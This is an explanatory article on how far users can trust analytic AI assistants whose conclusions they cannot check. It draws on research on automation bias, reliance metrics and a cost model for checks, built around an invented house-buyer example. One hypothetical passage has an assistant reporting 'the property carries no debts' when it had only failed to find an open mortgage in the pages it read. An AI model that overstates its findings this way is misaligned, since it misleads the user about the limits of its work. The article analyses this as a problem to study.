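# Analytic AI Assistants and Trust in Conclusions the User Cannot Check

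## What an analytic assistant does and why its user may be unable to check it

An analytic AI assistant is software that takes a question in ordinary language, gathers or reads data, processes it by running code or by reading, and returns a conclusion in ordinary language. Its core is a large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce text. Developers connect the model to tools such as a code interpreter, a database or a file store. People use these assistants, for example, to add up a company's returned orders or to search many records for one entry.

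Researchers mostly call these systems data agents or data science agents. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Data Agents*, describe one as a mapping:

A: (T, D, E, M) → O

An analytic assistant takes a task and raw data, and produces an output using language models and an environment (databases, code interpreters, connections to other software). An ordinary user writes the task, supplies some or all of the data, and receives the output, but may never see the steps in between.

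*LLM-Based Data Science Agents* (Rahman, Bhuiyan and colleagues, 2025), a review of 45 data science agents, points out that a full analysis needs knowledge of the business, statistics, data engineering and programming, and that one person rarely has all of it. An assistant lets people without that training run the analysis anyway, but they are badly placed to notice when it has gone wrong. More than 90 percent of the systems in the review had no explicit mechanisms for trust and safety.

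### An invented example: the house buyer

Suppose a woman wants to buy a house in a country whose language she cannot read. The seller's agent sends her 400 pages: the sale contract, extracts from the land register and a bundle of older deeds, some of them scans. She uploads everything to an assistant and asks whether the property carries any debts. Two minutes later, the assistant answers that it carries none. A debt secured on a house can pass to the new owner, so a mistake could cost her a great deal.

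Four hundred ordinary pages is a realistic amount to give an assistant. That comes to a few hundred thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and the ChatGPT assistant accepts up to 2 million in a single text document, according to OpenAI's help page *Uploading files and audio to ChatGPT*.

### From question to conclusion

The assistant first has to decide what the question means. "Debts" might mean only mortgages, or it might also include unpaid property tax, arrears to a residents' association, or a builder's claim for work on the roof. The answer repeats the buyer's word, and unless it also defines that word, she does not learn which meaning the assistant used.

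*How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?* (Gu, Shang and colleagues, 2023) gives a hypothetical example of the same problem. An analyst asks how many items bought in November were returned. The assistant writes code, runs it and reports 5. The right answer was 2, because he wanted distinct products and the assistant had counted units. He had read the explanation and skimmed the code before accepting the number, and he noticed the mistake only when he compared his result with those of two colleagues who had done the analysis themselves. Gu and colleagues expect such misreadings to persist whichever model the assistant uses, because ordinary language is ambiguous.

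The assistant then chooses which sources to read. It may work through every page, or it may search for passages that look relevant and read only those. OpenAI's *Data analysis with ChatGPT* warns that a file can upload successfully and still be too large, complex or image-heavy for complete analysis. It advises users to ask about specific sections if the result seems incomplete, but this helps only a user who can tell that it is. The house buyer sees that her upload succeeded, but not which pages the assistant used or whether the seller's agent left any out. The code that ChatGPT runs for data analysis also cannot fetch anything from the web, so it cannot use a register entry from last week unless somebody supplies it. *LongDA* (2026), a benchmark for analysis over long documents, attributes much of the difficulty of real analytical work to finding and understanding the documents, whereas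 most existing systems assume clean and well-documented inputs.

To clean and combine the material, the assistant extracts text from scans, matches names and joins tables so that it can compare the contents. If the owner divided the plot in 1998 and the part with the house got a new number, an assistant that matches on the new number drops a mortgage recorded under the old one, even though the mortgage still burdens the house. No error message appears. *Fail Loudly* (Yan, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes similar failures with tables. An agent asked to set two top-five rankings side by side joined them with no rule for which rows belonged together. It produced a well-formed table that paired every entry in one ranking with every entry in the other, giving 25 rows instead of five. In another case, a join ran without an error message but lost a year of data. The paper uses the term "silent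 errors" for wrong results that look like normal answers and show no sign of failure, and it reports hundreds of them in its test runs.

The assistant then computes or reads, and how much a user can inspect depends on which. Computation leaves code, which ChatGPT users can open through a "View Analysis" option when it appears in a response, according to the University of Maine System's *ChatGPT* guide. OpenAI tells users to review the code, the outputs and the assumptions before relying on a result. The buyer's question calls mostly for reading, which may leave no useful code to inspect. OpenAI and Anthropic also restrict access to the model's intermediate reasoning, which a user might otherwise check instead. OpenAI's developer guide *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*, which uses o3 and o4-mini as its examples, explains that users get the reasoning only as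 a summary. Anthropic hides the reasoning text of its Claude models by default on Claude 5 and later, though developers can request a summary.

The assistant's last step is to decide what its findings amount to and write that down. Suppose it found a mortgage from 2009 and, forty pages later, a bank's letter about repayment. Local law determines whether the letter ended the mortgage or whether only a cancellation in the register could do that. From the same work, the assistant could write "I found no open mortgage in the pages I could read" or "the property carries no debts". The buyer got the second sentence, which leaves out the conditions.

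Mistakes in this chain usually carry over into later steps. Zhu and colleagues describe the typical sequence, in which misreading a database's layout leads to a wrong query, then to flawed preparation, a misleading analysis and a bad decision. If the assistant lost the old plot number early on, it can do every later step correctly and still be wrong, so checking only the final reasoning will miss the error.

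Zhu and colleagues classify these systems by who is supposed to catch errors, using a scale modelled on the one for self-driving cars. It runs from level 0, where people do everything, to level 5, where people have no part. At level 1 the assistant answers queries and the human verifies the outputs. At level 2 it carries out particular procedures within a process that a human manages. At level 3 the agent designs its own sequence of steps under human supervision, and at level 4 it works unsupervised while the human looks on. In 2025 they saw the field moving from level 2 to level 3. The house buyer is on paper a supervisor, but because she cannot read a page of the file, she is in practice an onlooker, a role the system was not designed for.

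### Four barriers to checking

Verification, or checking, means finding out whether a conclusion is right without relying on the assistant's own assurance. An analyst who filters the rows herself learns about the data as she works, whereas one who receives a finished result has to learn about it afterwards. Gu and colleagues describe this as a shift in the analyst's work from doing analyses to evaluating them. Four things can prevent a user from checking a conclusion.

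The most obvious barrier is language. The buyer cannot compare the answer with the pages because she cannot read them. A bilingual friend removes this barrier for the passages they have time to look at together.

Lack of subject knowledge is a separate problem, and the friend may have it too. A native speaker buying a first house can read every word of a register extract without knowing which section lists mortgages or whether a bank's letter cancels one. A local property lawyer solves this problem and, for a foreign buyer, the language problem too.

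Lack of time is harder to solve by handing the check to someone else. Reading 400 pages at two minutes a page takes more than thirteen hours. A lawyer who knows where to look will need far less time, and several readers can divide the pages, but if the seller wants a signature this afternoon, there may be no one who can finish. Lack of time also affects people who have every skill the check requires. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) argues that when a task demands more than people have the time and attention to process, they may default to relying on the model's output without properly verifying it.

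The last barrier is missing access to the data or to the steps. A second person helps here only if they have another source of information. Like the buyer, the lawyer cannot see which pages the assistant skipped, but the lawyer can order a fresh extract from the land register and look for debts there. This tests the conclusion without reconstructing how the assistant reached it. It works for a house because the register is public. When the only data are in a company's closed database, an outsider cannot run this kind of check.

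### Trust, reliance and their failures

The terms for these situations come from research on cockpits, ships and control rooms. In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley distinguished the use of automation from its misuse (overreliance) and its disuse (neglect or underuse). They said false alarms commonly cause disuse. They used a fourth term, abuse, for when designers and managers automate a function without due regard for how this affects human performance.

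*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives examples of both misuse and disuse. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene after an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost part of the benefit. Lee and See explain such cases in terms of trust, which they define as the attitude that an agent, human or automated, will help a person reach her goals when she is uncertain and vulnerable. Trust guides reliance, which is a behaviour, especially where a complete understanding of the system is impractical. Other factors also affect reliance, so an operator may trust a system but lack the time to engage it, and a buyer may distrust an assistant but sign anyway because the deadline leaves her no better option.

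Lee and See then asked whether trust matches what the system can do. They called trust that exceeds the system's capability overtrust, trust that falls short of it distrust, and trust that matches it calibrated trust. They added that trust can be more or less specific. Suppose someone has seen an assistant translate menus well and therefore believes what it says about mortgages. Their trust has low specificity because it extends to the whole system, while their evidence concerns only one function.

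| Term | Meaning | The house buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | A user's expectation that the assistant will be right or helpful | She expects the answer about debts to be correct |
| Reliance | Acting on the assistant's output | She signs the contract |
| Overtrust | Trust higher than the assistant's reliability on the task at hand warrants | She feels certain, though the assistant often misreads scanned registers |
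| Overreliance | Accepting outputs that are wrong | She signs, and the house has a mortgage |
| Underreliance | Rejecting outputs that are right | She walks away from a house without debts |
| Appropriate reliance | Accepting right outputs and rejecting wrong ones | She signs if the house is free of debts and holds back if it is not |

The definitions of reliance in this table depend on the outcome, so even a buyer who signs without any check has relied appropriately if the answer happens to be right. Researchers therefore can't tell much about a person's judgement from one decision, and they look at rates over many outputs, some right and some wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues also use "overreliance" more broadly, to include handing a system a decision that the user should not have delegated at all.

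Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated cue instead of looking for and weighing other information. It leads to omission errors, in which people miss a problem because the system did not flag it, and commission errors, in which they follow a wrong recommendation without checking it or despite contrary evidence.

A second person is also prone to this bias and may not reduce it. Skitka, in *Automation*, a report to NASA, describes a flight-simulation experiment with 144 students, 48 working alone and 96 in pairs. An automated aid failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. The gauges and the map were always right, and the students knew that. They still made on average 1.85 omission errors and 3.25 commission errors, out of a possible six of each, and the pairs did not do significantly better than the students who worked alone. Telling students that they must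 verify every instruction made no significant difference either. Teaching them about the two kinds of error lowered commission errors to 2.59, compared with 3.84 under the ordinary training, but did not change omission errors. That result is more hopeful than the conclusion of *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review that found the bias in novices and experts, in individuals and teams, and concluded that training or instructions cannot prevent it.

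Skitka's pairs shared one screen and one automated aid, and the co-pilot had to work through 75 multiplication problems at the same time. A lawyer who reads the assistant's answer first and then looks through the same file is in a similar position. But the experiment gives little reason to doubt the value of a check by a lawyer who orders the register extract and forms a view before seeing the answer.

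## Three positions on relying without checking

The house buyer cannot check the answer she has been given about debts, and the seller is waiting for her signature. There are three positions on when it is reasonable to rely on an unchecked conclusion like this one. On the track-record position, a good measured record on similar cases is reason enough. On the check-first position, a conclusion that nobody has been able to check should not settle an important decision. On the graded position, how much to rely on a conclusion and how much to check it should depend on the chance of error, the stakes and what a check can catch.

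These positions are partly reconstructions. Much of the philosophy behind them is about human experts and computer simulations, and much of the experimental work is about small puzzles. Several authors also hold more qualified views than the positions their arguments support.

### The track-record position

Hardwig (1985) argues in *Epistemic Dependence* that it can be rational to believe something one cannot check. He believes that smoking causes lung cancer and that relativity physics is correct, but he has no evidence of his own for either belief, and he suspects he lacks the mathematical ability ever to get it for relativity. He holds that a layperson can rationally believe a claim if they have good reasons to believe that an expert has good reasons to believe it, even if the layperson cannot do the research, judge the expert's evidence or even understand it. If such beliefs were irrational,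 Hardwig argues, a large share of the beliefs in any complex culture would be irrational too, and people would become less rational as their culture's knowledge grew.

Hardwig also thinks insisting on one's own judgement makes matters worse. Someone who tried to be independent of experts on every subject would hold beliefs that are "relatively uninformed, unreliable, crude, untested". A patient should not make his own diagnosis, even after reading up on the illness. The buyer may be in the same position, since she could easily do worse than the assistant working through the register with a dictionary herself.

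According to Hardwig, B does need evidence that A has carried out the necessary inquiry. He does not ask for a count of A's past successes, so his argument has to be adapted somewhat before it supports the track-record position. It also fits an AI assistant badly in one respect, because he holds that a chain of appeals to authority must end with someone who has the evidence. If the assistant searched for promising passages and never opened the older deeds, nobody at the end of the buyer's chain has the evidence, and she cannot see whether the assistant skipped those deeds.

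Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, base trust on reliability instead. They write about computer simulations, which can have too many steps for any human to follow. Philosophers call such a process epistemically opaque. If researchers had to follow every step before believing a result, they could learn from very few simulations.

Computational reliabilism adapts a theory by the philosopher Alvin Goldman, on which a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman's example is an espresso machine. If a reliable machine made today's good cup, the same machine will probably make a good cup tomorrow, while a lucky cup from a bad machine gives no such assurance. In the same way, a researcher may believe the result of a reliable simulation without retracing the computation.

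Somebody still has to establish that the simulation is reliable. Durán and Formanek name four sources:

- verification and validation, which test the program against the mathematics it should implement and its results against measurements
- robustness analysis, which looks for results that many different models share
- a history of successful and unsuccessful implementations
- expert knowledge, which they consider weak on its own

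Past performance is only part of this list. They also expect a researcher who trusts a verification procedure to have reasons for trusting it.

Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extends the theory to machine learning and says that reliability is "not merely a matter of track record". He discusses a neural network that the computer scientists Wu and Zhang trained in 2016 to sort about 1,850 ID photos into criminals and non-criminals. It scored 0.954 on a standard measure of how well a classifier separates two groups, where 1 is perfect. When Wu and Zhang retrained it on randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48 percent, which suggests that it had not merely memorised the photos. Durán still denies that the network's output entitles anyone to believe that a person is a criminal. Criminality depends on laws and social circumstances, and the network's categories have no connection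 to what researchers know about either. He adds that developers can produce high accuracy by choosing convenient data and settings. So even Durán, the philosopher who comes closest to the plain track-record position, holds a more complex view.

The best empirical support comes from studies that compare formulas with professionals. Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000), in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, pooled studies of human health and behaviour in which a clinician and a statistical procedure made the same kind of prediction. The procedures were on average about 10 percent more accurate, and they did substantially better in 33 to 47 percent of the studies, depending on the analysis. Grove and Meehl, in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, found the mechanical method "almost invariably equal to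 or superior" across 136 studies. The advantage looks smaller in *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (2006), which covers 67 studies of mental health practitioners and finds the statistical methods "somewhat" more accurate. If a procedure has the better record, a human check can do harm, because an expert who overrules the procedure on instinct will often make the result worse.

This evidence supports relying on a tested procedure, but an analytic assistant differs from the procedures in these studies. Grove and Meehl compare two ways of combining a given set of data, such as test results and a life history. The buyer's assistant first had to find the data in 400 pages that included scans, and it can make mistakes in that search. A statistical formula also treats every case the same way, so its record shows how it will handle the next one, whereas an assistant plans new steps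 for each request.

The main objection is that a track record on one language or kind of data may not carry over to the case at hand. Durán and Formanek claim only that a reliable process will probably be reliable "in a similar situation", all else being equal. Durán's example of failure is Watson for Oncology, IBM's system for recommending cancer treatments. It succeeded in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its outputs matched or nearly matched the local clinicians' best diagnosis. Those clinicians can be wrong too, and Durán notes that many of IBM's claims for the system were exaggerated. He concludes that an algorithm may be only locally reliable.

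The buyer would need to know which of the assistant's track records applies to her case. It may have an excellent record on English contracts and a poor one on scanned land registers in the seller's language. She cannot settle this from her own experience, because people often misjudge how a language model's successes in one domain carry over to another, according to research that Ibrahim and colleagues review. Her experience is also too short. An assistant that is wrong one time in ten will still answer five questions in a row correctly 59 percent of the time, and thirty in a row about 4 percent. Goldman's inference also requires the same espresso machine to stay in place, but a company can replace the model behind an assistant without the user noticing.

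A defender of the track-record position can reply that the buyer should ignore general benchmark scores and ask how often this version of the assistant found the debts in registers from this country. If someone has tested it on 500 such files and it missed three debts, she has a better reason to rely on it than she has for most of what she believes. The reply is sound, but it depends on someone having checked those 500 answers by other means, which may not have happened for a new language, a rare kind of document or a recent model.

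### The check-first position

Explanations from AI systems often fail to improve people's decisions. Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that this is because explanations help only to the extent that they let a person verify the answer. An explanation can faithfully show how the system arrived at its answer and still leave the person unable to tell whether the answer is right.

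They illustrate this with a maze. If an AI system says only that a path to the exit exists, a person must either solve the maze or take the system's word. If the system also draws the path, the person can check whether it crosses a wall, which is quicker than solving the maze. Another system might call a film review positive and highlight the enthusiastic phrases that influenced its answer. Those highlights may be reassuring, but they don't show that the answer is right, because the review may end by calling the film terrible.

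Fok and Weld reviewed 29 comparisons from earlier studies for cases where a person and an AI system together did better than either alone. In 21, people could not use the explanation to verify the AI's answer, and the pair did not do better. In five, they could verify it, and the pair did better. In the remaining three, the pair did better without a verifiable explanation, but people who saw only the AI's recommendation and confidence score did as well. Fok and Weld used their own judgment to decide which explanations counted as verifiable, and a looser or stricter reading could put some studies in a different group.

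When people can verify answers, even a bad assistant is useful. In an example from the same paper, someone who classifies images with 80 percent accuracy works with a system that is right only 10 percent of the time. If she can tell when it is right, she accepts those answers and does the rest herself, and her accuracy rises to 82 percent (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8). If she accepted every answer without checking, her accuracy would fall to 10 percent. She can learn from the system's record how often to expect errors, but she has to verify its answers to find out which ones are wrong.

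The maze also shows why the buyer's question is hard. If the assistant had answered "there is a mortgage, on page 212", a bilingual friend could check that page. No single page can confirm that the property carries no debts. Similarly, a faulty path through the maze proves that the system made a mistake, but not that the maze has no exit. Fok and Weld call this one-sided verifiability. They also imagine a maze with three exits, where the question is which one is nearest. They suspect that drawing only the path to the recommended exit would not help much, but that drawing the shortest path to each exit would. For the buyer, the equivalent would be a list of every place where a debt could appear, with what the assistant found at each. She would still need help to use it, because checking an answer requires knowing enough about the task to recognise a right one.

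Fok and Weld do not conclude that people should never act on unchecked answers, so that part of the check-first position is a reconstruction. They allow that it can be appropriate for a person to defer to a system with a better record than her own. If she is right 60 percent of the time and the system 99.999 percent, she should go with the system when she is uncertain. They therefore object to the usual definition of appropriate reliance, which judges reliance by its outcome. A patient who went to the best doctor and had bad luck did not choose badly. They prefer to call reliance appropriate when a person relies on whichever she can expect to do better, herself or the system.

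*Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) takes a position closer to check-first. It argues that when an assistant answers a question by writing database queries, the answer should come with a record of the computation that someone else can inspect and rerun with the same result. The record should list the tables, filters and assumptions the assistant used, and its operations should match what the user asked for. An organisation could use the record to decide whether to show an answer, block it or pass it to a person.

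They argue that a right answer "is not sufficient evidence" that the system did the computation the user requested. Suppose an analyst asks which region had the highest average revenue per active customer last quarter, excluding trial accounts. The assistant instead adds up total revenue, including trial accounts, and names a region. The answer may happen to be right, but the same query could give a wrong one next quarter.

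To see how often this happens, Dutta and Moharir gave 100 database questions to Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, under three sets of instructions. The model got 20, 22 and 24 answers right. Of those, 11, 13 and 11 (46 to 59 percent) came from a computation that failed the check. The counts are small and the model did badly overall, so the percentages are weak evidence about today's best assistants. The test also compared each query with a single reference solution, which can fail a query that uses a different but valid method. Even so, the result weakens the track-record position, because a record that counts right answers will include lucky ones, whose methods are the least likely to work on new data.

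Dutta and Moharir say that even an open computation does not certify that the underlying data are complete. If the seller's agent left a deed out of the file, the assistant could document every step correctly and the buyer would still be wrong about the debts.

One objection to the check-first position is that people already depend on doctors and instruments they cannot check. Hardwig suspects he could spot only the more obvious quacks, because he would need to know what doctors know to judge his own. Asking a second doctor about the first would leave him just as dependent on doctors. Few people who use a microscope could derive its optics. If people had to check such sources before acting on them, ordinary life would stop, and it seems arbitrary to impose that requirement only on software.

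The reply is that the position requires somebody to check, but not necessarily the user. Doctors, for example, pass examinations and answer for their mistakes. In Durán's account, people can rely on the microscope because its makers built and calibrated it according to the laws of optics and because a trained community accepts or rejects what observers report. People can die when such checks are missing, and Durán cites the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine whose makers had not tested its software thoroughly. The machine showed operators cryptic error messages, had no independent safety mechanism to stop a software fault, and gave patients overdoses.

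This reply, however, accepts a kind of track record in place of a check on the conclusion itself. Usually nobody repeats a doctor's diagnosis of a particular patient, and the patient relies on the fact that others have checked the doctor. A defender of check-first who accepts this for doctors has to explain why a thoroughly tested assistant should not qualify. The most plausible explanation is that few assistants have been tested comparably on the user's kind of case. If so, the argument for checking first will weaken as testing improves.

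### The graded position

The third position lets reliance vary by degree, while the first two either permit or forbid it. Lee and See's idea of calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches what a system can do, already allows for this. Fok and Weld give practical examples of how a person might adjust their reliance. Experienced photographers leave the camera on automatic exposure most of the time and override it in snow, where they know it errs. Someone who knows that a system rarely raises a false alarm can accept its positive findings and examine only its negative ones. The buyer would then take a reported mortgage seriously at once and look harder at a report of no mortgage.

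People do seem to adjust in this way when they can. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, propose that people weigh the effort of checking against what they gain from being right. On this view, overreliance is a choice rather than a fixed flaw of the human mind. They tested the idea in five studies with 731 participants, who had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. They simulated an AI that was right 80 percent of the time, close to the 83.5 percent that people had managed alone in pilot tests.

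Some participants saw only the AI's suggested exit, and others also saw its path highlighted on the maze. In small and medium mazes, the highlighted path did not clearly change how often people accepted wrong suggestions. In the largest mazes, which were 50 by 50 squares, people who saw the path accepted fewer wrong suggestions, because following it took far less effort than solving the maze. When the researchers wrote the path out in words ("left, up, right, up"), people accepted more wrong suggestions than with the highlighted path. When the researchers coloured the path blue from the point where it went through a wall, people accepted no wrong suggestions, though only 15 participants saw this version.

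Participants also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the reward for solving a maze correctly was 50 cents instead of one cent. In the last study, people put a higher money value on explanations that were easier to understand and on explanations for harder mazes.

The graded position is realistic given these results, since people did check more when checking took less effort or brought more benefit. But the participants had two advantages that the buyer lacks. They could easily see whether a line crossed a wall. They had also practised with the AI and learned after each practice maze whether they had been right, so they had some idea of how often it erred.

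### When a check pays

Vasconcelos and colleagues describe how people choose, and a rule for how they should choose follows from calculating average losses. If p is the chance that the assistant's answer is wrong and L is the loss from acting on a wrong answer, someone who relies on the assistant without checking loses p × L on average.

Now suppose that she can buy a check at cost c, and that the check catches an error, if there is one, with probability d. She then suffers the loss only if the answer is wrong and the check misses it, so her average loss is p × (1 − d) × L, plus the cost c. The check has reduced her average loss by p × d × L. It pays when

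c < p × d × L

Suppose the assistant's answer to the buyer has a one in ten chance of being wrong (p = 0.1) and a hidden debt would cost her €50,000. If she relies on the answer without checking it, she loses €5,000 on average.

Backtranslation is a cheap check. For €50, a translator puts the assistant's translation of the passages it considers decisive back into the original language, and a friend who reads that language compares the two versions. This can expose a mistranslated clause but not a problem on pages the assistant skipped, so suppose it catches only one error in five (d = 0.2). It then saves 0.1 × 0.2 × €50,000, or €1,000 on average. A local lawyer charges €1,500, orders a fresh extract from the register and catches nine errors in ten (d = 0.9), which saves €4,500 on average. Both checks are worth buying, but the lawyer leaves her better off, with an average saving of €3,000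 after the fee, compared with €950 for the backtranslation.

She could also buy both. The lawyer's work leaves an average loss of €500. If the backtranslation catches a fifth of the errors the lawyer misses, it saves another €100 and costs €50. It saves nothing if it catches only errors the lawyer would have found anyway.

The answer depends on how much the buyer could lose. If she could lose only €500, perhaps because the seller has guaranteed to pay any larger debt, the backtranslation saves her an average of €10 and the lawyer €45. Neither is worth the money, so she should rely on the assistant without checking, even though it is wrong one time in ten. With p and d as before, the backtranslation is worth paying for only when L is above €2,500, and the lawyer only when L is above about €16,700.

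Checks can also go wrong in the other direction and raise an alarm about a house that has no debts. Let f be the chance that this happens when the assistant's answer is right, and F what it costs her. The check now pays only if

c + (1 − p) × f × F < p × d × L

Suppose that giving up a sound house would cost the buyer €20,000 in time, fees and disappointment. If the lawyer raises a false alarm in 5 percent of sound cases, this costs her €900 on average, and the lawyer is still worth hiring. But the backtranslation is not worth buying if it gives false alarms in more than about 5 percent of sound cases, and a clumsy translator could easily exceed that. If she treats an alarm from the backtranslation as a reason to call the lawyer, a false alarm costs €1,500 instead of €20,000. Even if one sound case in ten produced a false alarm, the average cost would be only €135.

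The calculation changes most if the lawyer uses the same assistant. Suppose he uploads the same file, reads the same summary and puts it on his letterhead. If the assistant missed the mortgage because the plot number had changed, it will probably miss it again. If d falls from 0.9 to 0.2, his work saves €1,000 on average and costs €1,500. He has to catch at least three errors in ten to be worth his fee. Hardwig's remark that consulting a second expert only extends one's reliance applies fully here, because both opinions come from the same source.

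| Check | Loss at stake | Cost | Average saving (p × d × L) | Worth buying? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backtranslation, d = 0.2 | €50,000 | €50 | €1,000 | Yes |
| Independent lawyer, d = 0.9 | €50,000 | €1,500 | €4,500 | Yes |
| Backtranslation, d = 0.2 | €500 | €50 | €10 | No |
| Independent lawyer, d = 0.9 | €500 | €1,500 | €45 | No |
| Lawyer using the same assistant, d = 0.2 | €50,000 | €1,500 | €1,000 | No |

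Overconfidence may harm the buyer more than the wasted fee. If an independent lawyer finds no error, the chance that the assistant's answer is wrong falls from 10 percent to about 1 percent. If the lawyer who used the same assistant finds no error, it falls only to about 8 percent. Both lawyers give her the same reassurance, so unless she knows how each of them worked, she will be much too confident in the second case.

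The rule also relies on averages, but a buyer who would be ruined by a €50,000 debt has good reason to pay more for a check than it allows. The cost c should include delay as well as the fee, since the seller may sell to someone else while the lawyer waits for the register.

The rule is hard to apply because the user rarely knows p or d. Ibrahim and colleagues note that reliable estimates of uncertainty are harder to compute for language models than for older predictive systems, so the assistant may not be able to supply p. The buyer can't estimate it from the file either, for the same reasons she can't check the answer. If she believes the assistant is wrong one time in a hundred when it is really wrong one time in ten, the lawyer seems to be worth €450 and she doesn't hire him. By following the rule, she then trusts the assistant too much while thinking she is being prudent.

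A defender can answer that the buyer doesn't need exact values. At stakes of €50,000, the lawyer is worth hiring whenever p is above about 3.3 percent, and the backtranslation is worth buying whenever p is above half a percent. The buyer only has to judge whether p is above these thresholds, and for scanned registers in a foreign language she has little reason to assume an error rate below 3 percent. This approach works well when the stakes are high and the check is cheap. It works less well for d, because nobody knows how many errors a check catches until someone has tried it on cases with known errors.

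### Where the facts decide

The three positions agree on many cases. Under all of them, the buyer should check if the assistant has no relevant record, the loss would be large and a good check is cheap. They differ when the record is good but the stakes are still high. Suppose careful tests put the assistant's error rate for such registers at 2 percent. On the track-record position, the buyer may sign. On the graded position, she should spend €50 on the backtranslation, which now saves €200 on average, but skip the lawyer, who would cost €1,500 and save €900 on average. On the check-first position, she still needs the lawyer, or someone else who can find out whether this particular house has debts.

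Part of this disagreement is about values, such as how much weight to give a small chance of ruinous loss, but much of it depends on facts that researchers can measure.

The choice between these positions depends partly on how often errors are hidden. If most failures came with an error message or an obviously absurd result, users could discard those answers, and the chance of error among the rest would be small, which would favour the track-record position. If wrong results mostly look like right ones, the chance of error stays high among the answers people use.

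It also matters whether users can find errors when they look. The advice to review the output before relying on it depends on d being reasonably high for the user's own check. If people who inspect an unfamiliar analysis miss most of its mistakes, their inspection takes time and gives them little protection, and a useful check must come from an independent source or a person with other skills.

Misleading surface cues are especially a problem for the graded position. People who cannot observe p have to infer it, and they may go by how fluent a translation is, how quickly the answer came or how confident it sounds. If those cues have little to do with accuracy, people will check accurate answers and accept inaccurate ones, however carefully they weigh whether to check.

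Checking aids could narrow the dispute by raising d or lowering c. The blue line in the maze did both, and with an aid that good, even someone who firmly trusts track records would lose little by checking. An aid that makes users feel they have checked, without helping them find errors, would leave p and d unchanged and make users more confident.

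## How overtrust is measured

To measure overtrust, a researcher needs to know how much the user trusts the assistant and how often the assistant is right on that kind of case. A trust questionnaire measures only the user's trust, typically by asking how far they agree with statements about the system on a five- or seven-point scale. A score of 6 out of 7 from the house buyer would be too high if the assistant missed one debt in three, but might be too low if it missed one in a thousand.

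A better question asks for trust in the same unit as reliability. The buyer could estimate how many of 100 such answers are right. If she says 95 and tests show 80, then

overtrust = expected accuracy − measured accuracy = 95 − 80 = 15 percentage points

A negative result would mean distrust, because the user's estimate of the assistant's accuracy is lower than its actual accuracy. Both figures have to be for the same task, so an estimate for land registers has to be compared with accuracy on land registers.

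Trust scores also predict behaviour only loosely. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants with higher questionnaire scores followed the AI's recommendations more often, but the scores accounted for about 18 percent of the variation in how often they did so (a correlation of 0.425). In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments on appropriate reliance, 20 of which also collected self-ratings such as trust or confidence. They concluded that such ratings do not necessarily show whether people rely on the right advice. For instance, a person may trust a system highly because it agrees with them.

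### Acceptance, overreliance and underreliance

Behavioural measures start from what people accept. The three simplest are

acceptance rate = accepted outputs / all outputs

overreliance rate = wrong outputs accepted / all wrong outputs

underreliance rate = right outputs rejected / all right outputs

Suppose an assistant gives 100 conclusions, and 80 are right. User A accepts all 100. User B accepts 80 at random. User C also accepts 80, but she has some ability to tell which are right.

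| | User A | User B | User C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right conclusions accepted (of 80) | 80 | 64 | 72 |
| Wrong conclusions accepted (of 20) | 20 | 16 | 8 |
| Acceptance rate | 100% | 80% | 80% |
| Overreliance rate | 100% | 80% | 40% |
| Underreliance rate | 0% | 20% | 10% |
| Correct decisions (right accepted plus wrong rejected) | 80 | 68 | 84 |

B looks perfectly calibrated because his acceptance rate equals the assistant's accuracy, but he makes more bad decisions than A, who never thinks about the answers. However serious each kind of mistake is, B could always do at least as well by either accepting everything or rejecting everything, because his random choices only mix those two policies.

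These rates also give two of the unknowns in the rule for when a check is worth making. If the check is the user's own review, the chance that it catches an error is one minus her overreliance rate, and the chance of a false alarm is her underreliance rate. In the earlier figures, a hidden debt costs €50,000, giving up a sound house costs €20,000, and one answer in five is wrong. On average, C's review then saves €6,000 by catching errors and costs €1,600 in false alarms. B's saves €2,000 and costs €3,200, so he would be better off not reviewing the answers, even if his time were free.

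### Telling right from wrong, and leaning towards yes

A low overreliance rate does not prove that someone can recognise errors, since a person who rejects everything has a rate of zero. Signal detection theory, a method from the study of perception, separates a person's ability to tell two kinds of case apart from their general readiness to say yes. Let h be the share of right conclusions that a user accepts and w the share of wrong ones. Then

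sensitivity: d′ = z(h) − z(w)

bias = −½ × [z(h) + z(w)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.9) is about 1.28. A d′ of zero means the user accepts right and wrong conclusions equally often. A negative bias means the user leans towards accepting.

For B, both shares are 0.8, so d′ is 0.84 − 0.84 = 0. For C, h is 0.9 and w is 0.4, so d′ is 1.28 − (−0.25), or about 1.5. B's bias is −0.84 and C's is −0.51. Leaning towards yes makes sense when most conclusions are right and a wrong one does little damage.

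A stern warning might make C more cautious without making her any better at spotting errors. If her bias moves to zero and d′ stays the same, her overreliance falls from 40 to about 22 percent, but her underreliance rises from 10 to about 22 percent, and she makes 78 correct decisions instead of 84. Reporting only overreliance would make the warning look like a success. Whether it was worthwhile depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is.

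The opposite shift can make explanations look more useful than they are, because when most advice is right, anything that makes people follow it more often raises the overall score. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that adding explanations to AI advice raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But it found no evidence that the effect of explanations on people's willingness to follow advice depended on whether the advice was right. Participants overrode wrong advice in 40.0 percent of trials without explanations and 37.7 percent with them, a difference that could easily be chance.

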